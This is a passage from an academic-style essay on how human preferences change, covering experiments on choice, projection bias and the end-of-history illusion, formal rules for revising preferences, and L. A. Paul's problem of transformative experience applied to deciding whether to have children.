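But researchers can correct for the problem by subtracting the change they find when people choose last. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 experiments that used this or another method that avoids it, with about 2,200 participants, and found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change how people rate things, though some of the change measured in the older experiments wasn't real.

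A 2010 experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan avoided the problem in another way. Participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too quickly to read, but they actually saw meaningless symbols, so their choices could not reveal which place they already preferred. Their ratings of the destinations they believed they had chosen still rose afterwards, but ratings did not rise when a computer chose for them.

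Participants in that experiment learnt nothing about the destinations, but they may have thought they had learnt something about themselves. Someone who believes she picked Greece over Thailand may conclude that she prefers Greece. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reports that choosing changes preferences mostly when the original preferences are weak or uncertain, and that learning and inference play a part. If a person already had a definite preference, such an inference would change only her belief about it. But preferences can be incomplete, and if she had none, the inference may have created one. That would be a new fundamental preference, but a weak one, and a much smaller change than the musician's reversal.

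### Moving house and growing older

Laboratory experiments usually end too soon to show how long a change in preferences lasts. In a 2012 study, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow instead examined the grocery purchases of American families who had moved from one state to another. The leading brand in one state may come second in another, so the researchers could compare migrants' purchases with those of people in their old and new states.

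When families moved to another state, about 60 per cent of the gap between their brand purchases and those of locals closed at once. If a brand had 30 per cent of the market in the old state and 50 per cent in the new one, its share among the migrants would jump to about 42 per cent. The rest of the gap took more than twenty years to halve, which would bring the share to 46 per cent. The immediate change reflects differences between the places, such as prices, advertising and what the shops stock. Since migrants and locals use the same shops, the lasting difference must come from the migrants' past.

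This is some of the best evidence that experience has lasting effects on what people buy, but it doesn't show that experience changes fundamental preferences. People who are content with one brand of mayonnaise may still not have tried a rival after twenty years. Stigler and Becker explained habitual buying this way, arguing that comparing products takes time and effort, so it can be sensible to stick with an earlier choice. A family could also prefer the old brand because it tastes of home, which would be closer to a fundamental preference, but we can't tell from shopping records which explanation is right.

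Other changes come with age. Kanwal and Tran summarise research suggesting that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions, while older adults give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. A survey that compares young and old people at one time can't show that ageing caused the difference, because the two groups also grew up in different conditions, so it is better to follow the same people for years. In 2006, Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer combined 92 longitudinal samples and found that people generally became more conscientious and emotionally stable, with much of the change between the ages of 20 and 40. Personality traits are not preferences, but a person who becomes much more conscientious would probably also come to want different things.

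Some of the change with age is derived. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999) asked people whether they would rather spend half an hour of free time with a close relative or friend, a new acquaintance, or the author of a book they had read. Older people tended to choose the person they were close to, but this tendency disappeared when they imagined that a medical advance would give them twenty more years of healthy life. Younger people who imagined that they were about to move far away alone chose more like older people. So older people may value company in much the same way as younger people do, but have less time for a new acquaintance to become a friend.

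This fits Stigler and Becker's explanation of why older people adapt less to a new environment. Older people have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ways, so they could behave differently from the young even with identical tastes. Such an explanation is less plausible for the adolescents, whose new interest in romance is hard to attribute to information about how long they will live.

### How well people foresee their own changes

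A person who applies the present-preference rule has to predict what her later self will do, and people seem to make a systematic mistake here. They realise that their wants will change but underestimate by how much. In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin called this projection bias and expressed it in a formula:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the later state + α × utility in the present state

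The number α runs from 0, where the prediction is accurate, to 1, where the person expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose the musician now values music at 10 and banking at 4, her year at the bank will reverse these values, and her α is 0.6. She predicts that she will then value music at (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 10) = 7.6 and banking at (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 4) = 6.4. She sees that she will care less about music but wrongly expects to go back to it, much like Everitt and colleagues' "ignorant" agent. With these values, she will make this mistake whenever α is greater than 0.5.

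A 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen shows the bias at work. They asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be either hungry or full. Some were hungry when they chose and others had just eaten. The percentages who chose an unhealthy snack were:

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
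| Hungry when choosing | 78 | 42 |
| Full when choosing | 56 | 26 |

The workers took their later hunger into account, since more of them ordered unhealthy snacks for a time when they would be hungry. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it would have passed by the following week. As a rough illustration, one can treat the percentages as utilities and assume that people predict correctly when their present and later states match. Among full workers choosing for a hungry time, the share ordering unhealthy snacks was 30 points above the low of 26, out of the 52 points between 26 and 78, which gives an α of about 0.42. The choices of hungry workers ordering for a full time give an α of about 0.31.

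People don't learn anything new about chocolate by getting hungry, so learning is an unlikely explanation. But hunger passes, and one could say the workers had a constant preference for eating such foods when hungry. The experiment is good evidence that people misjudge how a change in their state will affect what they want, but weaker evidence that any fundamental preference changed.

Projection bias also affects what people buy. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang found in 2007 that people who ordered winter clothing from a catalogue on an unusually cold day were more likely to send it back. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, a return was about 4 per cent more likely. The gym studies suggest that people also fail to foresee that they will form habits. When Dan Acland and Matthew Levy paid students to exercise in a similar experiment, the students went to the gym more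 often afterwards, but they had not predicted this effect of the payments.

In a 2013 study, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson claimed that people underestimate how much they will change. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and favourite things. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than those ten years younger predicted. For example, 28-year-olds reported more change than 18-year-olds predicted. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to think they had only recently become the person they would remain.

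It also appeared in what people said they would pay for concerts. They would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

The comparison has weaknesses. The predictions and the reports came from different people, and those looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues addressed this by using a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and argued that the reports were realistic. Some of the apparent illusion could also come from people who expect to change but don't know in which direction. Suppose a man scores 4 for how much he values tradition and thinks that in ten years he is equally likely to score 3 or 5. His best single guess is 4, so he seems to predict no change, although he is certain that he will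 change by one point.

Later studies have found the pattern in other groups. Gregg Van Ryzin reported in 2016 that public service professionals expected their motives for working to change less in the future than they remembered them changing in the past. In 2022 Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found a weaker illusion among Japanese than among American participants, so its size may depend on culture. These studies also rely on what people say about themselves, and none shows that the changes are fundamental. Someone may have a new favourite band because she has since heard a better one, even though her underlying taste in music is the same.

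Even so, projection bias and the end-of-history illusion suggest a reason, besides those Strotz gave, why people so rarely restrict their own future choices. Many may not expect their wants to change much.

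## Rules for revising preferences consistently

When experience changes one preference, others often have to change with it. Suppose a woman prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. Then she eats all three again and finds that she prefers Chinese to Afghan. If she keeps her other two preferences, the three will form a cycle, so she has to give up at least one of those two.

Given a person's old preferences and a change in one of them, a rule of revision determines how the rest must change. It applies only once an experience has changed a preference. Whether she should have gone to the restaurants is a question for the present-preference rule.

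### The nearest consistent ranking

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, uses the three restaurants to explain a rule that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed in the 1990s. Hansson treats a ranking as a list of comparisons between pairs. The woman's old list has three entries: Afghan over Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi over Chinese, and Afghan over Chinese. His rule considers every consistent ranking that contains the new preference and picks the one that differs least from the old list. Leaving out ties between restaurants, she has three candidates:

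| New ranking, best first | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

The rule excludes the last candidate, which reverses her old ranking, but leaves the other two tied. To break such ties, Hansson adds information about which preferences the experience has "loosened". If a superb Chinese meal changed her mind, her comparisons involving Chinese food should change first, and she ends up with the first ranking. If the cause was a bad Afghan meal, she ends up with the second.

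Without that information there can be many ties. Grüne-Yanoff mentions that his favourite lunch place has 23 items on its menu. If he came to prefer the item he had ranked last to the one he had ranked first, 22 new rankings would tie as the closest to the old one. The 21 items in between would keep their order, but each would have to go either above the old last item or below the old first one, and there are 22 places to split them.

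Adopting a new preference in this way is called revision. Hansson distinguished it from three other operations, which the restaurants can also illustrate:

- **Contraction** removes a preference. Suppose the woman merely stops preferring Afghan to Chinese and has no view about that pair. If she still preferred Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, transitivity would commit her to the preference she has just lost. So she has to drop one of these as well.
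- **Addition** brings in a new alternative. If a Danish restaurant opens, her three old comparisons can stand, and she can put the newcomer in any of four places.
- **Subtraction** takes an alternative away. If the Bangladeshi restaurant closes, she still prefers Afghan to Chinese and has nothing to adjust.

Gaps in a ranking can make revision easier. Suppose two people both prefer Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Chinese to Bangladeshi, but only the second has compared Afghan with Chinese, and he prefers Afghan. If both then come to prefer Bangladeshi to Afghan, the first can leave his other preference as it was. The second has to reverse another preference, because he now prefers Bangladeshi to Afghan, Afghan to Chinese and Chinese to Bangladeshi, which is a circle.

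### Why change as little as possible

Hansson's rule is based on conservatism, the principle that a person must change their preferences no more than the new preference makes necessary. Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for this principle.

It takes effort to work out which preferences have to go to restore consistency, and more effort to get rid of them. An addict may accept that consistency requires him to give up a craving, yet still feel it for years.

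Preferences also store the results of past thinking. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone who spent months reading two long biographies and came to prefer one of them. She may have forgotten her reasons, but the preference preserves the conclusion she reached, and dropping it needlessly would waste that work.

The last reason is that people need fairly stable preferences to carry out long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves. The philosopher Michael Bratman has done most to develop this idea, though he wrote about intentions rather than preferences. In 1987 he argued that an intention, unlike a mere desire, settles what a person will do later and comes with its own rational requirements. Someone who has made a plan should often refuse to reconsider it, because this saves limited time and attention and helps her resist temptation. In later work he argued that people also have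 general policies for governing themselves, which connect the different parts of a life and help make it the life of one person.

Strohmaier and Messerli apply the same reasoning to preferences. If a paper cut from a philosophy article could make a student prefer another subject, and such accidents kept happening, she would never finish a degree.

These reasons allow exceptions. In Grüne-Yanoff's version of the principle, a person may keep a preference as long as it is consistent with her others and her reasons for it are better than her reasons against it. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve similar food. Whatever turned the woman against the first probably applies to the second too, so she has good reason to rank the Chinese restaurant above both. Only one of the two rankings that Hansson's rule left tied puts the Chinese restaurant first,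 but the rule counts comparisons and, as Grüne-Yanoff admits, can't easily take account of such reasons.

It is also doubtful whether the three reasons support counting comparisons. Reversing one preference about careers can ruin more plans than reversing ten about lunch. The point about past thinking applies only to preferences a person reasoned her way to, and she absorbed many others as a child.

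### Bradley's generalised conditioning

Hansson's lists show what a person prefers but not how strongly, and they leave out her beliefs. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) offers a rule that includes both strength of preference and belief. The rule uses Jeffrey's decision theory, in which any proposition can have a desirability as well as a probability.

Take a set of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and suppose that an experience changes how probable or how desirable a person finds them. Let p and v be her old probabilities and desirabilities, and q and w her new ones. For any other proposition X, Bradley's rule, which he calls generalised conditioning, gives:

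q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

Σ means a sum over all the possibilities, and p(X | Aᵢ) is the probability of X if Aᵢ is true. The first equation gives her revised beliefs. In the second, for each way X could be true, one takes its old desirability and adds the change in the desirability of Aᵢ, then averages the results using the new probabilities.

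For example, suppose either Tom or Ann has booked tonight's office dinner, and a colleague thinks each equally likely. Tom chooses the Chinese restaurant four times out of five and otherwise the Afghan, while Ann does the reverse. The colleague rates an Afghan dinner at 7 and a Chinese one at 3, and doesn't care who booked it. The desirabilities are therefore:

- Tom booked: (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 7) = 3.8
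- Ann booked: (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 7) = 6.2

She hopes it was Ann. If a rumour raised her probability of a Chinese dinner from 0.5 to 0.75, then by the first equation her probability that Tom booked would rise to (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.65.

Now suppose that there is no rumour, but her tastes have reversed, so that she rates Chinese at 7 and Afghan at 3. Her probabilities stay the same, and the second equation gives:

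- Tom booked: (3 + 7 − 3) × 0.8 + (7 + 3 − 7) × 0.2 = 6.2
- Ann booked: (3 + 7 − 3) × 0.2 + (7 + 3 − 7) × 0.8 = 3.8

So she should now hope that Tom booked. This preference is derived, and the rule shows how it follows from a change in her more basic taste for food.

The rule is correct only if her conditional preferences stay fixed, a requirement that Bradley calls rigidity. A conditional preference is what a person prefers on the supposition that something is true. In Bradley's example, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. He phones, learns that it will be fish, and takes white. He now knows which of his conditional preferences to act on, and neither has changed.

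Some experiences do change conditional preferences. Bradley points out that someone who learns about the effects of heavy drinking by getting drunk may also change other attitudes, and not because of what he learnt. The bereaved woman who lost her taste for company may be another case. Before the letter came, she may have preferred a party to an evening at home even on the supposition that the person she loved had died. If so, the letter changed that conditional preference, and she can't work out her new attitudes simply by putting the news of the death into Bradley's equations. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, therefore describes such methods as tools in the "art of judgment" and not as valid rules of inference.

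One can restore rigidity by choosing a finer set of possibilities. But according to Grüne-Yanoff, Bradley's rule can connect any two coherent states of mind, given a suitable choice of possibilities. The rule therefore excludes no change between such states until someone has specified which attitudes the experience changed directly.

### Measuring how far preferences have moved

The rule has the same weakness in the restaurant problem. The possibilities that change in desirability are the restaurants themselves, so putting the Chinese restaurant into the second equation as X just returns the new desirability one assigned to it. The woman therefore has to assign numbers to all three restaurants before she can use the rule, and these numbers already settle the ranking. Bradley's rule permits all three candidate rankings, even the upside-down one. Grüne-Yanoff objects that it contains no measure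 of similarity between old and new desirabilities, so she can't use it to work out which change is smallest.

He tried adding one and found that different measures disagree. Suppose that she gives Afghan, Bangladeshi, Chinese and Danish restaurants desirabilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She could move Afghan to the bottom or swap Afghan and Chinese. The move to the bottom is smaller if one counts the restaurants that have to be moved, because only Afghan does. The swap is smaller if one adds up the changes in desirability, keeping the numbers equally spaced, because it totals 4 points rather than 6. Both changes reverse three comparisons, and Hansson's rule rejects both because reversing two would be enough.

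Grüne-Yanoff thinks that counting comparisons is right, because each changed comparison is a judgement that the person has to revise. One could reply that some judgements are much harder to revise than others. Hansson's count treats reversing a slight preference for tea over coffee the same as reversing a strong preference for one career over another. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Bradley's model contains useful information about degrees of desire that Hansson's lacks.

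The two approaches are closer in how they treat undecided people. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a student who can't decide between biology and sociology. Bradley would represent her as two "avatars", one who scores biology 10 and sociology 5 and one who does the opposite. She prefers a subject only if both avatars do. If she settles on biology, she loses the second avatar. Hansson does much the same with a set of rankings instead of avatars.

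### When different properties start to matter

Dietrich and List's theory explains why preferences change, which Hansson's and Bradley's rules do not. It attributes a change in preference to a change in which properties of the options motivate a person.

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate it with a student choosing between three degrees. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics. Physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. The student also has a fixed way of weighing these properties. She ranks having both above having only the professor, that above having only the mathematics, and that above having neither. Her preferences then depend on which properties move her at the time:

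| What moves her | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Professor only | Medicine, then physics and biology tied |
| Mathematics only | Physics, then medicine and biology tied |
| Neither | All three tied |

Suppose she starts out caring about both and then stops caring who teaches her. Medicine no longer has any property she cares about, so she now prefers physics, although she weighs the properties as she always did. Her preferences can't be circular, because they all come from a single ordering. But the change needn't be conservative, since if she were comparing fifty degrees, losing interest in one property could reorder most of the list.

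The main objection concerns the fixed weighings. Another student likes great professors but dislikes mathematics so much that she ranks an option with neither above any option with mathematics, even one with a great professor. She will never prefer physics to medicine, whichever properties move her. If the professor moves her, whether or not mathematics does too, she prefers medicine because of its professor. If only mathematics moves her, she prefers medicine because it has so little mathematics. If neither moves her, she is indifferent. Yet people who hate mathematics sometimes come to love it. The theory could represent this only as a change in the weighing, and Dietrich and List don't explain how that might happen. Strohmaier and Messerli see no principle of rationality that would forbid such a change, and they doubt that a law of psychology does.

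They also question whether the theory covers fundamental change at all. Ranking one set of properties above another looks very much like having a preference. If it is one, the student's preferences between degrees derive from it, and this underlying preference never changes.

### Commitments and the force of an experience

Strohmaier and Messerli's own theory instead starts from the question of why the same experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. Doyle and Paris are medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. During their training, they both witness a patient's tragic death. They already knew that patients die, so neither learns anything relevant, and the death affects them equally. Yet Doyle switches to physics while Paris stays in medicine.

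To explain the difference, Strohmaier and Messerli give each preference a degree of commitment, which measures how hard it is to dislodge. Commitment isn't the same as strength. A fickle lover's desire is strong but easily dislodged, since he wants someone desperately on Monday and someone else on Wednesday. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but it might take a religious conversion to reverse that preference. Commitment also isn't the same as a higher-order preference, although wanting to have a preference may make a person more committed to it.

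In this theory, an experience suggests a new preference and has a certain intensity. The person adopts the new preference if the intensity is at least as great as the sum of the commitments they would have to give up. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine and has an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6 and Paris's is 8, so only Doyle's preference reverses.

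If a preference changes, the new ranking is the one that gives up the least total commitment. Suppose Doyle ranked medicine first, physics second and biology last, with a commitment of 6 to preferring medicine to physics and 3 to preferring each of them to biology. If he comes to prefer physics to medicine, he can swap those two and give up only the commitment of 6. Moving biology to the top as well would give up 12, so biology stays last.

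The theory also implies that holding one preference can make another harder to change. Suppose Doyle had ranked biology between medicine and physics, with a commitment of 2 to preferring medicine to biology and 3 to preferring biology to physics. To put physics above medicine, he would also have to give up one of these preferences. The smallest total commitment he could give up is 6 + 2 = 8, which is more than the experience's intensity of 7, so he would remain a medical student. With a slightly more intense experience he would switch, and his new ranking would be biology, physics, medicine. Hansson's count of comparisons would have left this ranking tied with another, as it did for the restaurants, but the commitments break the tie.

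All this depends on measuring commitment and intensity on the same scale. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest estimating the intensity of an experience by how pleasant or unpleasant it is, perhaps with surveys, but they admit that accurate measurement would be very difficult. Rough levels such as "high" and "medium" wouldn't solve this, because we would still need to know whether a medium experience can overcome a medium commitment. And if the only evidence that Doyle's commitment was below 7 is that he switched, then his low commitment can't explain why he switched. Stigler and Becker's "euphoric capital" has the same problem.

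The theory also fits poorly with much of the evidence about how preferences change. Hearing a melody for the thirtieth time or going to the gym once more is hardly intense, yet repetition seems to affect what people like and do. One could treat a month at the gym as a single experience, or assume that each visit weakens a commitment. But Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what determines commitments, and they consider whether people have them at all an empirical question.

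### What an orderly change leaves open

Even if someone solved these problems, a rule of revision could show only that a change was orderly. That is still worth knowing. If a woman's preferences about her career and her marriage changed after one Chinese meal, her friends would be right to suspect that something other than the meal had changed them.

But an orderly change can go in either direction. Bradley proves that if generalised conditioning can take a person from one state of mind to another, it can also take them back, provided no possibility has been ruled out. The number of reversed comparisons is also the same in both directions. So if the musician's year at the bank changed her in an orderly way, a banker who changed in the opposite way would pass the same tests, and the tests give no reason to prefer either result.

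Conservatism also preserves the faults of the ranking a person starts with. Suppose an employer prefers any male applicant to any female one, then meets a woman so impressive that he prefers her to one of the men. The smallest consistent change makes an exception for her and leaves his prejudice against all other women intact. He may have excellent reasons to give up the prejudice, and under Grüne-Yanoff's principle those reasons could override conservatism, but he would not find them by counting comparisons.

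The intensity of an experience is also a poor guide to whether a change in preference is reasonable. Strohmaier and Messerli think it improper to change one's preference for one's life partner because of the weather. Their condition rules out such a change when a committed husband experiences a drizzle. But it would allow the change after a frightening enough storm, if that experience somehow favored leaving his wife, because the condition ignores whether the experience is relevant to the preference.

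The young Russian who signed away his estates might also have changed in an orderly way. Over the years he could have come to prefer keeping the land, adjusted a few other preferences to fit, and left the rest alone. His wife could check every step and still not know whether his new preference was better than the old one, because she would need a test of whether a preference is worth having.

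## Choosing an experience whose effect on oneself cannot be foreseen

The musician could decide about her year at the bank because she could put a number on each of the two lives it might lead to. L. A. Paul argues that nobody can do this for some of life's biggest choices.

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul imagines a single chance to become a vampire. As *Vampire Problems in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation* retells the case, the vampire gains eternal youth and a craving for blood. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* adds that the chooser's friends and family have already become vampires and assure the chooser that life is better that way. But no human knows what being a vampire is like, and the friends and family may be enthusiastic because becoming vampires changed what they care about.

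### What an experience teaches and what it changes

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learnt this any other way. Paul illustrates the idea with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who knows all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. A first taste of Vegemite, the Australian spread, is a more ordinary example.

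A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences, which tasting Vegemite rarely does. The musician's year at the bank changed hers, but it was not epistemically transformative if she knew what both lives would be like for her. In that case, she only had to decide which of her two sets of preferences to follow. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative, such as having a first child. A woman about to have her first child doesn't know what it will be like, so she doesn't know what she will want afterwards. Paul's examples are whether she will care less about her career and whether she will love her cat as much.

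Paul's main case is a healthy couple who can afford a child and decide whether to have one by imagining their lives with and without a child. To choose rationally, they would have to estimate, at least roughly, how good each life would be for them. But the value of life with a child depends mostly on what it is like to have one, and Paul thinks they can't know this beforehand. Looking after a niece can teach them how to change a nappy, but it doesn't involve the pregnancy, birth or hormonal changes that come with having their own child. They may rate the childless life at 5, but they have no grounds for rating life with a child at 1 rather than 9. If they guessed 9 and were right, it would be by luck, and the guess still wouldn't be rational. Deciding to stay childless isn't rational either, because it depends on the same comparison.

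The argument applies only to people who choose on this basis. A king who wants a child because he needs an heir can choose rationally. But having another reason as well is not enough. A man may also want to pass on his genes, but Paul replies that being a father might be so good or bad for him that it outweighs the value of doing so.

Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how likely each outcome is. A cautious person can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and an optimist can choose the option whose best outcome is best. Paul answers that using these rules still requires knowing how good or bad each outcome would be. A diner who has eaten good and bad seafood can use them to choose between the steak and the octopus. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but she doesn't know how delicious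 or how disgusting it might be. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy object to the cautious rule for a different reason in a blog post, *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2013). If bitterly regretting a child is worse than never having one, the rule implies that everybody should stay childless, including a woman who is sure she would love a baby.

Paul's claim about values is too strong. Nobody has to be eaten by a shark to know that it would be worse than a quiet evening, and Paul accepts this. Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera object that if we can rank such horrors without having lived through them, it would be strange if we could say nothing about slightly less extreme outcomes. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite still knows that it won't be worse than losing a leg. But such limits help with a choice only if they show that the new experience would be better than the alternative,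 or that it would be worse. It seems that parenthood could turn out either better or worse than a childless life, so the couple still need to know more.

Doctors face a version of this problem when they ask for informed consent, because a patient can understand every statistic about a treatment without knowing what life after it will be like. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* applies Paul's account to psychedelic drugs, which may also change what the patient cares about.

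### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks people can still choose rationally whether to have such an experience if they ask instead whether they want to discover what it is like and who they will become. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can't compare its taste with that of an apple, but she can know now whether she wants to find out what it tastes like. Paul calls the value of finding out revelatory value, and it doesn't depend on whether the discovery is pleasant. On this view, a big decision is about "whether or how to make a discovery about who you will become".

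But Paul also wants such choices to be authentic. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, quote her definition of an authentic choice, which requires "experiential or imaginative acquaintance with objects of deliberation". On Paul's view, a woman who has a child to find out what it is like can't imagine being a parent beforehand, so by Paul's own definition her choice doesn't seem to be authentic.

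Paul could answer that the woman is deliberating about the discovery, and that she has made enough discoveries to know what they are like. But discovering that one loves being a parent is very different from discovering that one regrets it, and she can't tell which it will be. The swamping argument also applies to curiosity. If fatherhood might be bad enough to outweigh a man's wish to pass on his genes, it might also outweigh his curiosity. To avoid this, Paul has to say that curiosity should decide the matter whatever the experience is like. That is a substantial claim about what people should care about, and many prospective parents would reject it.

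### What other people can report

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in 2015 that a person can know how good or bad an experience is without knowing how it feels. Someone who has never had a kidney stone can learn from patients that it is very painful, and those who have also broken a leg can tell her which was worse. She can also watch how people with kidney stones behave, or reason from similar experiences of her own. She can then decide whether to drink more water to prevent one, even though she still doesn't know how it feels.

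It is easy to predict that one would dislike having kidney stones, because nearly everyone does. Parents disagree more about having children. In a 2016 survey by Geißler and Laude, about a fifth regretted it. A prospective parent would therefore like to hear from parents similar to her. Paul and Healy say this won't help, because she can't know which parents she resembles until she has a child and sees how it affects her. Paul adds in her book that no good research shows which personality types become happier after having a child.

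This is a good reason for her to be unsure, but not to ignore the reports. A patient who reads that a drug helped 60 per cent of people in a trial doesn't know whether she is like those it helped, but the trial is still evidence about what it will do for her. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives its writer's view, held since 2013, that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child.

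According to Mathony and Messerli, Paul accepts that someone who wanted to maximise subjective value and relied only on the survey data should not have children, because parents in every comparable group report being less happy. She again objects that deciding this way is inauthentic, since the person would be following the averages instead of her own sense of what the life would be like. But if the surveys do bear on how a child would affect that person, the value is not hidden in the way the original argument required. Someone who cares about the outcome then has some reason to look at them, even if one shares Paul's unease about letting them decide.

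### Future utility as an uncertain fact

Paul compares the prospective parent to a man who can't work out what a lottery ticket is worth because he doesn't know what the prize is. Pettigrew replies, in effect, that the man can still list the possible prizes and estimate how likely each one is. Likewise, the prospective parent doesn't know how much utility she would get from being a parent, but she can assign probabilities to the possible amounts, as she could with any other unknown fact about the world.

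Suppose that among parents who used to be like her, having children has a utility of 2 for 40 per cent and 4 for the other 60 per cent. She divides the outcome "I become a parent" into "I become a parent and it is worth 2 to me" and "I become a parent and it is worth 4 to me". The value of each is now part of its description, so she doesn't need to imagine parenthood to know it. The expected utility of having a child is:

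(0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 4) = 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2

If she assigns a childless life a utility of 3, she should have the child. She doesn't need precise percentages, because with those utilities having a child is the better choice as long as the less happy parents make up under half of the total.

A small chance of an extreme outcome can matter more than the split between the two groups. If she also thought there was a 2 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth −20 to her, perhaps because of a severe and lasting depression, the expected utility would fall to (0.98 × 3.2) − (0.02 × 20), or about 2.7, and she should stay childless. Testimony is least helpful about such cases, because few people have lived through them and those who have may not want to talk about it. Pettigrew's method lets her calculate with whatever probabilities she has, but some may be little better than guesses.

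Yoaav Isaacs objects that a utility of 4 may not mean the same for one parent as for another, since utility scales are arbitrary. *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021) builds on Pettigrew's method but relies instead on facts that apply to every kind of experience. It argues that these facts always tell a person at least the general shape of the range of possible utilities. Both approaches also assume that a prospective parent should care how much the child will be worth to her later self, which someone who follows the present-preference rule might deny.

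### Deciding with the experience left blank

Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, accept that a prospective parent can't know what the experience will be worth to her. They argue that she can often choose rationally anyway, because other considerations may decide the question. In their example, a woman gives 40 per cent of the weight to what her partner wants, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what being a parent would be like. Each consideration gets a value between 0 and 1 for each option. Her partner very much wants a child, and money favours neither option.

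| | Weight | For a child | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's wishes | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Money | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it is like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |

Without the unknown row, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if being a parent were awful and the remaining 0.25 all went to not having a child, that option would score only 0.425. So she should have the child, whatever being a parent is like. In general, the choice is settled if the gap between the known scores is at least as large as the weight of the unknown. If money had counted wholly against having a child, the known scores would have been 0.40 and 0.35, and the experience could have decided the choice either way. An experience with more than half the weight can always do so.

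Reuter and Messerli asked 53 people without children to imagine deciding whether to become parents, and to rate from 0 to 10 how much weight they would give six considerations. Imagining what being a parent would feel like came fourth, averaging 7.68, behind discussing the decision with their partner (8.66), costs (8.26) and fit with their other goals (7.85), although the differences between these four were not significant. Being happy to become a different person, which is close to what Paul recommends going by, came fifth, and it came first only when another group considered becoming vampires.

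The feel of being a parent received 17 per cent of the total weight. Reuter and Messerli then used each person's weights to test all 32 combinations in which the other five considerations could each count wholly for or wholly against having a child. On average, those five settled the choice in about 65 per cent of the combinations, whatever being a parent would feel like. This is an estimate from a model, since nobody in the study was making the decision and the researchers did not ask whether each consideration counted for or against having a child.

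The 17 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A participant who rated all six considerations equally would have given each a sixth of the weight, or about 17 per cent. To give the experience at least half the weight, a participant who rated it at 10 would have had to rate the other five at an average of 2 or less. Two of the items, talking to one's partner and reading about the pros and cons, are more ways of deciding than reasons for or against having a child. With fewer and better-chosen items, the experience might have received a much larger share.

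The model also can't represent Paul's worry about swamping. Because no value can exceed 1, the experience in the example can never count for more than 0.25, however wonderful or terrible it is. The weights might also change once the child arrives. Reuter and Messerli point out that 28 people who were already parents gave similar ratings, except that they cared less about costs. But these parents were reporting how they had decided at the time, not what they would give weight to now.

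### The bias towards what one can judge

In *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) offer another explanation of the low weight, which is that people tend to neglect even important considerations when they find them hard to judge. Their example is a novice buying a diamond, who may care a great deal about clarity but goes by size because he doesn't know how to assess clarity. A dishonest dealer can then overcharge him for a large, cloudy stone. Prospective parents might similarly concentrate on money because they can put figures on it.

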